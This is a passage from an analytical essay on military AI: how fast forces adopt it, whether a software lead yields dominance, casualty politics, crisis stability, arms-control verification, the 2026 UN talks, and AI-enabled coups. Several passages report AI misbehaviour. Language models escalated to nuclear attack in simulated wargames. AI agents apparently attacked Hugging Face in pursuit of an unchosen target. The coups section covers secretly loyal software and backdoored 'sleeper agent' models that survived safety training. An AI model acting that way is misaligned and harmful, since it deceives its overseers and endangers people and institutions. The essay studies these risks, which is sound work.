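The barriers are lower for simple weapons. The LUCAS drone flew in combat less than a year after its maker won a $30 million contract. Ukraine has cut approval of uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, partly because it can afford to lose a cheap drone that fails. Approving an autonomous bomber that way would be unwise. The United States rushed the B-29 into production in the Second World War and lost more of the bombers to engine trouble than to the enemy.

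Steckler's study covers only one country, so it can't show that the United States adopts AI more slowly than its rivals. China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, and no outsider knows how well they would adapt in combat.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, give another reason why machines may not reduce the need for capable people. They separate prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which decides what matters. They argue that judgment becomes more valuable as prediction gets easier, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. Software may predict accurately that enemy trucks will cross a bridge tonight, but somebody has to decide whether to destroy a bridge that their own army needs next week.

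Software is likely to replace people in tasks such as logistics, where data is plentiful and the goal is clear. People are likely to keep the advantage in tasks such as strategy, where data is scarce and the goal is hard to define. Intelligence work has plenty of data but requires difficult judgments, so people and software should work together. Automation is dangerous when the goal is clear but the data is poor, because a machine may assign high confidence to the wrong target and attack it.

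The American air war against Iran in 2026 fits this argument fairly well. An official quoted by Steckler said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, so finding targets no longer limited the number of strikes. The strikes did not bring strategic success. One hit a school in Minab and killed more than 175 children and teachers. Whatever part software played in that attack, identifying targets faster gives people more decisions to make in the same time.

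*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that war may not supply the good data and clear judgment about goals that AI needs. If so, automation favours states with well-educated officers and institutions that can agree on what they want, and a poor state that imports drones can't import these too. The paper dates from a time when most AI systems did one narrow task. Current systems can plan and carry out long projects, so software will probably take over more of the planning than Goldfarb and Lindsay expected. Their point about goals has held up better. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, pursued a target that OpenAI had never chosen.

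### Could a lead in software bring sudden dominance?

In the strongest version of the claim about copyable software, one state makes a breakthrough, installs it everywhere and dominates its rivals before they can respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that states may race for AI that they could use this way. In 2018, Horowitz thought it unlikely that any country would gain a large enough lead in general AI to secure its position before others caught up. He relied partly on forecasts of AI progress that now look slow, so his timing deserves less weight than his argument about adoption.

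The military value of a lead depends on how fast the technology is improving. If a capability doubles every *d* months and one state is *t* months ahead, its advantage is a factor of

*2^(t/d)*.

If military software doubles in effectiveness every year, a side with a three-month lead has software only 19% more effective than its rival's. If AI speeds up its own development until effectiveness doubles every month, the same lead makes the software eight times as effective. People who expect sudden dominance generally expect this kind of acceleration, while sceptics doubt that it will happen or that it would carry over to war.

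Hardware would still improve slowly. Even if factories doubled their output every year, a leader that started level with its rival would have only 19% more output after three months. By the square law, an eightfold advantage in software is worth about 2.8 times as many machines, so a rival with three times as many machines could still win. The leader would also have to overcome Steckler's barriers, and could upgrade only machines that already had suitable sensors and computers. A sudden advantage is most plausible in cyber operations, which avoid most of these delays.

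Imitation also limits a lead, although a military model that outsiders can't query is harder to copy than a commercial one. A rival with a larger fleet might need only the second-best software, unless the leader used the first few months of its lead to disable the rival's computers or factories.

Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle. China has at least 600 warheads by outside estimates. An attacker that had a 99% chance of destroying each one would leave six on average, enough to destroy several cities. For even odds of destroying all 600, it would need about a 99.9% chance against each, assuming the results were independent. They would not be, because a missile submarine that escaped would keep all of its warheads. Missile defences might stop a few survivors, but a government would have to risk its cities on systems it had never used in a nuclear war.

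Better AI could weaken this protection by finding submarines and mobile launchers or by breaking into the networks that control them. In the ChinaTalk interview, Horowitz mentions ocean sensing as a possible result of advanced AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) presents a debate among experts over whether such AI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of destruction. A nuclear state that feared losing its deterrent could use existing technology to build more warheads, hide them better or put them on higher alert.

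A state that is falling behind might attack first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that if the United States were clearly heading for overwhelming military superiority, China might use force to stop it while it still could. Horowitz replies that such an attack makes sense only if general AI arrives at a single identifiable moment, coming second is worthless, and the attacker knows when and where to strike. A leader with any doubt about these conditions would have good reason to wait rather than attack a nuclear power. Sabotage is less risky than open war, and *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will use it against rivals' AI projects.

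Nuclear deterrence protects a state's survival much better than its interests abroad, and Russia's arsenal has not even stopped Ukraine from bombing refineries inside Russia. A state with much better software might therefore win a naval battle, break a blockade or force its rival out of a neighbouring country, while both governments took care to avoid nuclear war. Countries without nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally have less protection. A major power would have overwhelming superiority over Ethiopia, for example, even without a breakthrough in AI, though it would still need people to occupy the country.

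## Starting wars and holding power without soldiers

Soldiers limit what a government can do, because voters dislike losing them and because they sometimes refuse orders. A government whose machines do most of the fighting would be freer to start wars abroad and to use force at home.

### Casualties and the decision to fight

Suppose a government values some goal at *V* and has a chance *p* of getting it by war. It expects to pay *M* in money and *L* in political damage from its own dead. War looks worthwhile if

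*pV > M + L*.

If a government values victory at 100 (*V*), has a 60% chance of winning (*p*), and would lose 30 in money (*M*) and 40 in casualties (*L*) (all invented numbers), its expected gain is 60 and its loss is 70, so it stays at peace. If machines cut *L* to 10 but raise *M* to 40, the loss falls to 50 and the government fights. But the enemy may buy machines too. If that lowers *p* to 45%, the expected gain falls to 45 and the government stays at peace again. Fewer casualties therefore make an attack more tempting mainly for a state whose victim can't get machines of its own.

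The political scientist John Mueller estimated *L* for the Korean and Vietnam wars in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973). Public support fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. On that pattern, a war with 1,000 casualties would keep about 15 points more support than one with 10,000. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler replied in *Success Matters* (2005) that Americans will accept heavy casualties if they expect to win. If they are right, machines that save lives would add little support for a war that is going badly. Casualties also put less pressure on a government that voters can't remove. Russia was still fighting in the autumn of 2026 after its losses had risen, by Western estimates, to about 50,000 dead and wounded a month.

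In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested whether drones make people more willing to use force. They gave Americans descriptions of hypothetical operations and randomly varied the details, including whether drones or ground troops would do the fighting, so differences in support should come from those details. People were generally more willing to support drone strikes than ground operations, though the effect was uneven. But comparing drones with ground troops makes the effect of drones look larger, because a government that fears casualties can already bomb from crewed aircraft. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat.

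The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* argues that robots could also help an American president avoid Congress's limits on military deployments. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report a deployment of forces within 48 hours and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress agrees to a longer stay. A president who sends only machines might claim there is nothing to report. The essay offers no data, but the Obama administration made a similar argument in 2011, when the bombing of Libya passed 60 days. The administration told Congress that the operation did not count as "hostilities", partly because no American ground troops were involved and Americans faced little danger. Many of the aircraft had pilots, so a president doesn't need autonomous weapons to make this case. The essay also predicts that enemies who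 can't reach soldiers will attack tourists, students and embassy staff instead, which would bring back some of *L*.

Voters might still object to the machines themselves. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. In January 2026, respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In every country, they gave the lowest rating to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. They would probably have rated an attacking weapon lower.

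Support depended more on people's general attitudes to technology than on moral principle. All else equal, people who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher supported the six uses 0.45 points more, and people who were one point more hawkish about military force supported them 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions barely affected overall support, though it lowered support for the fully autonomous weapon. People who saw more danger in AI were slightly more supportive, and Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may fear falling behind rivals. The survey did not cover Ukraine or Russia, and it did not ask about starting a war. It is therefore evidence that many voters would tolerate these weapons, but not that they would support more wars.

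### When the enemy shoots down a machine

Machines may make a crisis easier to control once it has begun, because no one dies when a drone is shot down. Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He had national security professionals play through a crisis in which an enemy shot down one of their aircraft, which was either crewed or a drone. Players who lost a drone escalated less, and a survey experiment and case studies supported the result. Wargames involve few teams, so they are better for understanding players' reasoning than for measuring the size of the effect.

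The United States followed the same pattern in a real crisis, using less force after the loss of a drone than after the death of a contractor. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone that cost more than $100 million. President Trump approved strikes on Iran and then cancelled them, saying they might kill 150 people and would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed an Iranian-backed militia two days later, and within a week it had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. A crowd had also attacked the American embassy in Baghdad before Soleimani was killed, so the contractor's death was not the only difference between the two cases.

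If each loss is less dangerous, both sides may take more risks. Suppose a country sends ten crewed flights a year along a rival's border. The rival shoots down 2% of them, and half of those incidents lead to fighting, so the country should expect one fight every ten years. If it sends 100 drones a year instead, the rival might shoot down 10% of them. Even if only 5% of those incidents lead to fighting, the country should expect one fight every two years. Lin-Greenberg's result concerns what happens after a loss, so drones could still cause more fights overall.

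Machines are also a poor way to show commitment to an ally. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea, and a North Korean attack that killed many of them would put enormous pressure on Washington to fight. The destruction of as many drones would not create that much pressure. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a RAND wargame and finds that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones for similar reasons.

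### Less time to think

A crisis is unstable if each side fears that the other will attack and would rather attack first. Suppose that a war costs *A* for the side that strikes first and *B* for the side that waits and gets hit, while peace costs nothing. If a commander thinks there is a chance *q* that the enemy is about to strike, striking first looks better when

*q > A/B*.

With *A* at 40 and *B* at 100, the commander needs to be more than 40% sure. If fast machines make a first strike so effective that *A* falls to 10, that threshold drops to 10%. In the salvo model, the fleet that fires first can escape damage entirely. The enemy's commander can do the same calculation, which gives each side another reason to suspect the other.

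In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer imagine two hostile swarms of autonomous weapons watching each other at close range. Each side could lose its swarm within seconds, so it has a reason to program its machines to fire at the first sign of attack. If the software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a missile launch, the two swarms could be fighting before any person notices. Neither country can rule this out by testing, because a proper test would need the other country's swarm and secret software.

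On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles after its satellites misread sunlight on clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He had a few minutes to decide, whereas two opposing swarms might react to a false alarm in less than a second.

False alarms can be rare for each machine and still common across a fleet. If 100 pairs of opposing machines watch each other around the clock, and each pair has one false alarm every 10,000 hours, there will be a false alarm about every four days. If a human check catches 99% of them, one will get through about every 14 months. Human approval is a bottleneck in combat because it takes time, but here the delay is useful because it allows for that check.

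Financial markets have had accidents like the one Altmann and Sauer describe. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, as trading programs reacted to one another's sales. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Two hostile armies have no shared system that could pause them both in this way.

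Machines can also make it safer to wait. A pilot who thinks a missile is coming must act to survive, but a commander can order drones to hold fire even if the enemy destroys some of them. Thousands of cheap drones hidden across a country are also a worse target for a first strike than a few expensive ships in one harbour. Crisis instability therefore depends on where the machines are and what rules they follow, as well as on how autonomous they are. Still, holding fire gives up some of the speed that made autonomy attractive. Wong and colleagues found that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in their game.

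AI advice to leaders is another risk. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played the leaders of rival countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear attack. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar problems, and stronger reasoning did not remove them. All of these models are now old and the wars were simulated, so the results don't predict how current models will behave, but they are a reason to test them.

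### Why limits are hard to verify

Rivals who both fear a sudden attack could agree to limit the weapons that make one possible, but each would want proof that the other was complying. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed each bloc 20,000 tanks, and inspectors could visit bases and count them. Fujimoto and Benz describe a harder case under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, where inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 from the similar-looking but permitted SS-25. AI has no equivalent measurement, because nobody can yet examine a trained network and prove to a rival what the network will do.

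Inspectors could count uncrewed jets and ships as they count tanks. They would struggle to count small drones, which Ukraine alone builds by the million, and they could not count copies of software at all. An inspector might confirm that a drone runs an approved program that needs an operator, and the next day its owner could install one that attacks by itself. A country that broke a tank treaty would need months or years to build the tanks, but a thousand technicians who took ten minutes per drone could convert 100,000 drones in about 17 hours, and a radio update might be faster.

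States also have to agree on what they are limiting. A UN expert group adopted a definition in 2026 that covers weapons "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with lethal results and without an operator's intervention. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) say they think this is too broad, because it could cover a weapon that destroys only missiles but can kill people with falling debris. Inspectors would also have to decide whether a remotely controlled drone is already "capable" if it needs only an update to attack by itself.

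One proposal is to check attacks instead of weapons. In a 2013 paper on treaty compliance, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that each weapon should keep a sealed record of the operator's order and the data behind it. The owner would immediately give an international body a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the record. The record could stay secret, but the owner could not alter it later without changing the code. If somebody questioned an attack, inspectors could open the record and check for a human order. This could work for attacks that the owner admits to, but it would do less about a secret fleet. A record that an operator pressed a button is also weak evidence that the operator considered the attack. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an attack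 at present.

Another proposal is to put the checks into computer chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, describe chips with an additional processor that could prove what the main chip had been used for, or block forbidden uses. Rivals would have to trust the design, so they might develop it together, or each side might supply its own processor and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would watch production and take some finished chips apart. If they test a share *s* of all chips and a cheat has tampered with *n* of them, the chance of testing at least one bad chip is

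*1 − (1 − s)ⁿ*.

Testing one chip in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 bad chips and a 95% chance of catching a batch of 3,000. But a spy trying to steal a powerful model might need only one bad chip.

This approach suits data centres better than drones. Aarne and Petrie concentrate on the most powerful chips and accept that the approach would miss small amounts of computing. MonoRace, the software that beat champion drone pilots, ran its motor control on a small microcontroller. An agreement based on chips might therefore limit who can train the most capable AI but barely affect cheap autonomous weapons.

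States sometimes make promises without inspections to verify them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a large lead in AI to destroy them, so that they would not attack first. A public promise helps if breaking it would harm the United States more than it would benefit it. But a country that AI had made overwhelmingly strong might care little about its reputation, and a later president might have different aims. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make a US attack difficult or impossible, such as limits built into hardware. They think it is hard to reassure rivals who are certain that the United States will dominate them, but more feasible if rivals are unsure, because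 a modest increase in their confidence in US restraint might then be enough to prevent a war.

### What the 2026 Review Conference decided

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

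The talks made some progress in 2026. A United Nations transcript records that the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. The report contained elements of a possible agreement but left open whether that agreement would be legally binding. In the autumn, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a briefing from the campaign of that name, urged governments to seek a mandate for a new protocol at the convention's Review Conference in November.

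After a week of talks in Geneva, countries agreed on November 21 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The expert group will develop the text and recommend its legal status, which could still be a binding protocol (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

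Supporters of a ban could write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The chair of the expert group had already warned in March that some might try (Al-Monitor, 2026). The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but many other countries destroyed their stocks. Several European countries have recently left the treaty because they fear Russia. States would likely leave a ban on autonomous weapons too if their neighbours had such weapons.

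### Soldiers who refuse orders

The same machines could change who holds power inside a country. A ruler who wants to seize a parliament or fire on a crowd needs people to do it. In August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after three days. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other units cleared the streets, and a court martial imprisoned him.

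A ruler with units to spare can survive some refusals, as China's leaders did. If a coup needs all 20 of its units and each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 obey is only 12%. If any 15 of the 20 would be enough, the chance that enough obey is 99%. Obedience also spreads, because officers watch what others do and want to be on the winning side.

Machines could reduce those 20 decisions to one. If all 20 units consist of machines run by the same command system, whoever controls that system can use them all.

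On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly and avoided violence, and 190 lawmakers got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. Robots given such an order would probably not have hesitated unless someone had programmed them to.

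### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could openly demand military AI that obeys the leader instead of the law. Someone who helps build the software could make it secretly loyal to them, so that it behaves normally until they need it. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup, break into military computers or design weapons. The plotters would not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

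Every copy of a piece of software with a secret loyalty has that loyalty, much like a shared fault that only one person knows about. If AI systems help to train their successors, they could pass it on. Experiments suggest that such loyalties would be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

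Auditors can sometimes find a hidden aim in a model. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, four teams looked for one that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. An army that buys software without the weights or training data would be in the fourth team's position.

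Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers and governments train AI to refuse to help with coups, have independent experts check it for secret loyalties, and guard its training against insiders. They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems, and no single person to control a large part of the armed forces' machines.

Dividing control can be very effective at stopping a plotter. Suppose that a large domestic deployment requires approval from three of five bodies, and each has a 10% chance of siding with the plotter. If their choices are independent, the chance that three or more approve is about 0.9%. If the president appoints the heads of all five, their choices are not independent and the chance could be much higher. The rule also creates a military weakness, because an enemy who destroyed three of the five bodies could prevent a lawful deployment.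 An exception for emergencies would solve that problem, but a plotter would probably claim an emergency.

Machines that refuse illegal orders need a way to recognise them. On the night of Yoon's martial law decree, the order came from the elected president, and South Korea's Constitutional Court did not remove him until four months later. Software that refused too readily might fail in a real invasion, and an enemy would try to trick it into refusing. A narrower rule, such as refusing to operate inside a parliament building unless parliament had asked for help, is easier to apply.

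### Who else has to cooperate

A plotter who controls the army still has to govern. In March 1920 right-wing troops took Berlin in the Kapp Putsch, and the regular army declined to fight them. The elected government fled, but the putsch lasted only four days. Workers went on strike across Germany, many civil servants ignored the new rulers, and the central bank refused to give them money.

Machines would not have printed the banknotes or run the trams. Today's military machines also depend on technicians to charge, arm and repair them, who could sabotage them or stay at home. Police officers have local knowledge that newly arrived drones lack. Courts, regional governments and rival services could resist, especially if they had machines of their own. A coup that relied on present-day drones would therefore face much the same obstacles as one that relied on soldiers.

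The obstacles shrink as software takes over more civilian work. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million, together about one for every 60 people. Software that reads messages and recognises faces could do much of that work with a far smaller staff. If AI also handled tax collection and payments, a strike by civil servants would be less of a threat. Widespread resistance therefore protects a country better when people still run its ministries than when software does, though officials may cooperate anyway once they believe the plotters have won.

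### Mass armies and political rights

Rulers who need millions of soldiers may have to offer them something in return. If machines make those soldiers unnecessary, citizens could lose a source of bargaining power that helped some of them win the vote.

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage examined the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They attribute the huge armies of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries largely to railways, which could move and supply far more men than wagons could. They argue that armies shrank late in the twentieth century because weapons that could hit accurately from a distance made mass armies less useful.

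*War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), by Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, models an elite that extends political rights so that citizen-soldiers have a reason to fight hard. Some history supports the model. Swedish reformers campaigned under the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote", and Sweden adopted general conscription in 1901 and a broad male franchise in 1909. Britain gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, set a lower age for those who had served in the war, and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting teenagers for Vietnam. Scheve and Stasavage also found that countries that mobilised mass armies for the First World War raised taxes on the rich much more than countries that did not.

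There are many exceptions to the link between military service and the vote. Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1814 but gave richer men more voting power until 1918. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without serving in the army, while women in Switzerland, which conscripted only men, could not vote in federal elections until 1971. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), Adam Przeworski studied how countries extended the suffrage and found instead that elites mostly gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution, and gave it to women for electoral reasons. But elites fear revolution partly because a conscript army may side with the crowd, and replacing conscripts with machines would weaken that threat too.

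Recent history suggests that citizens don't quickly lose their rights when governments stop drafting them. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and most of western Europe has suspended or abolished conscription at some point since 1960. None of these countries took the vote away from its citizens. But their professional soldiers still came from the population, and their governments still needed people to work and pay taxes. Rulers who can pay outsiders have sometimes stayed in power without their citizens' support. When mass protests began in Bahrain in 2011, for instance, the monarchy had oil money and security forces with many foreign recruits. It also brought in Saudi and Emirati forces, and it survived. A government with an army of machines and an automated economy to tax would depend on its citizens even less.
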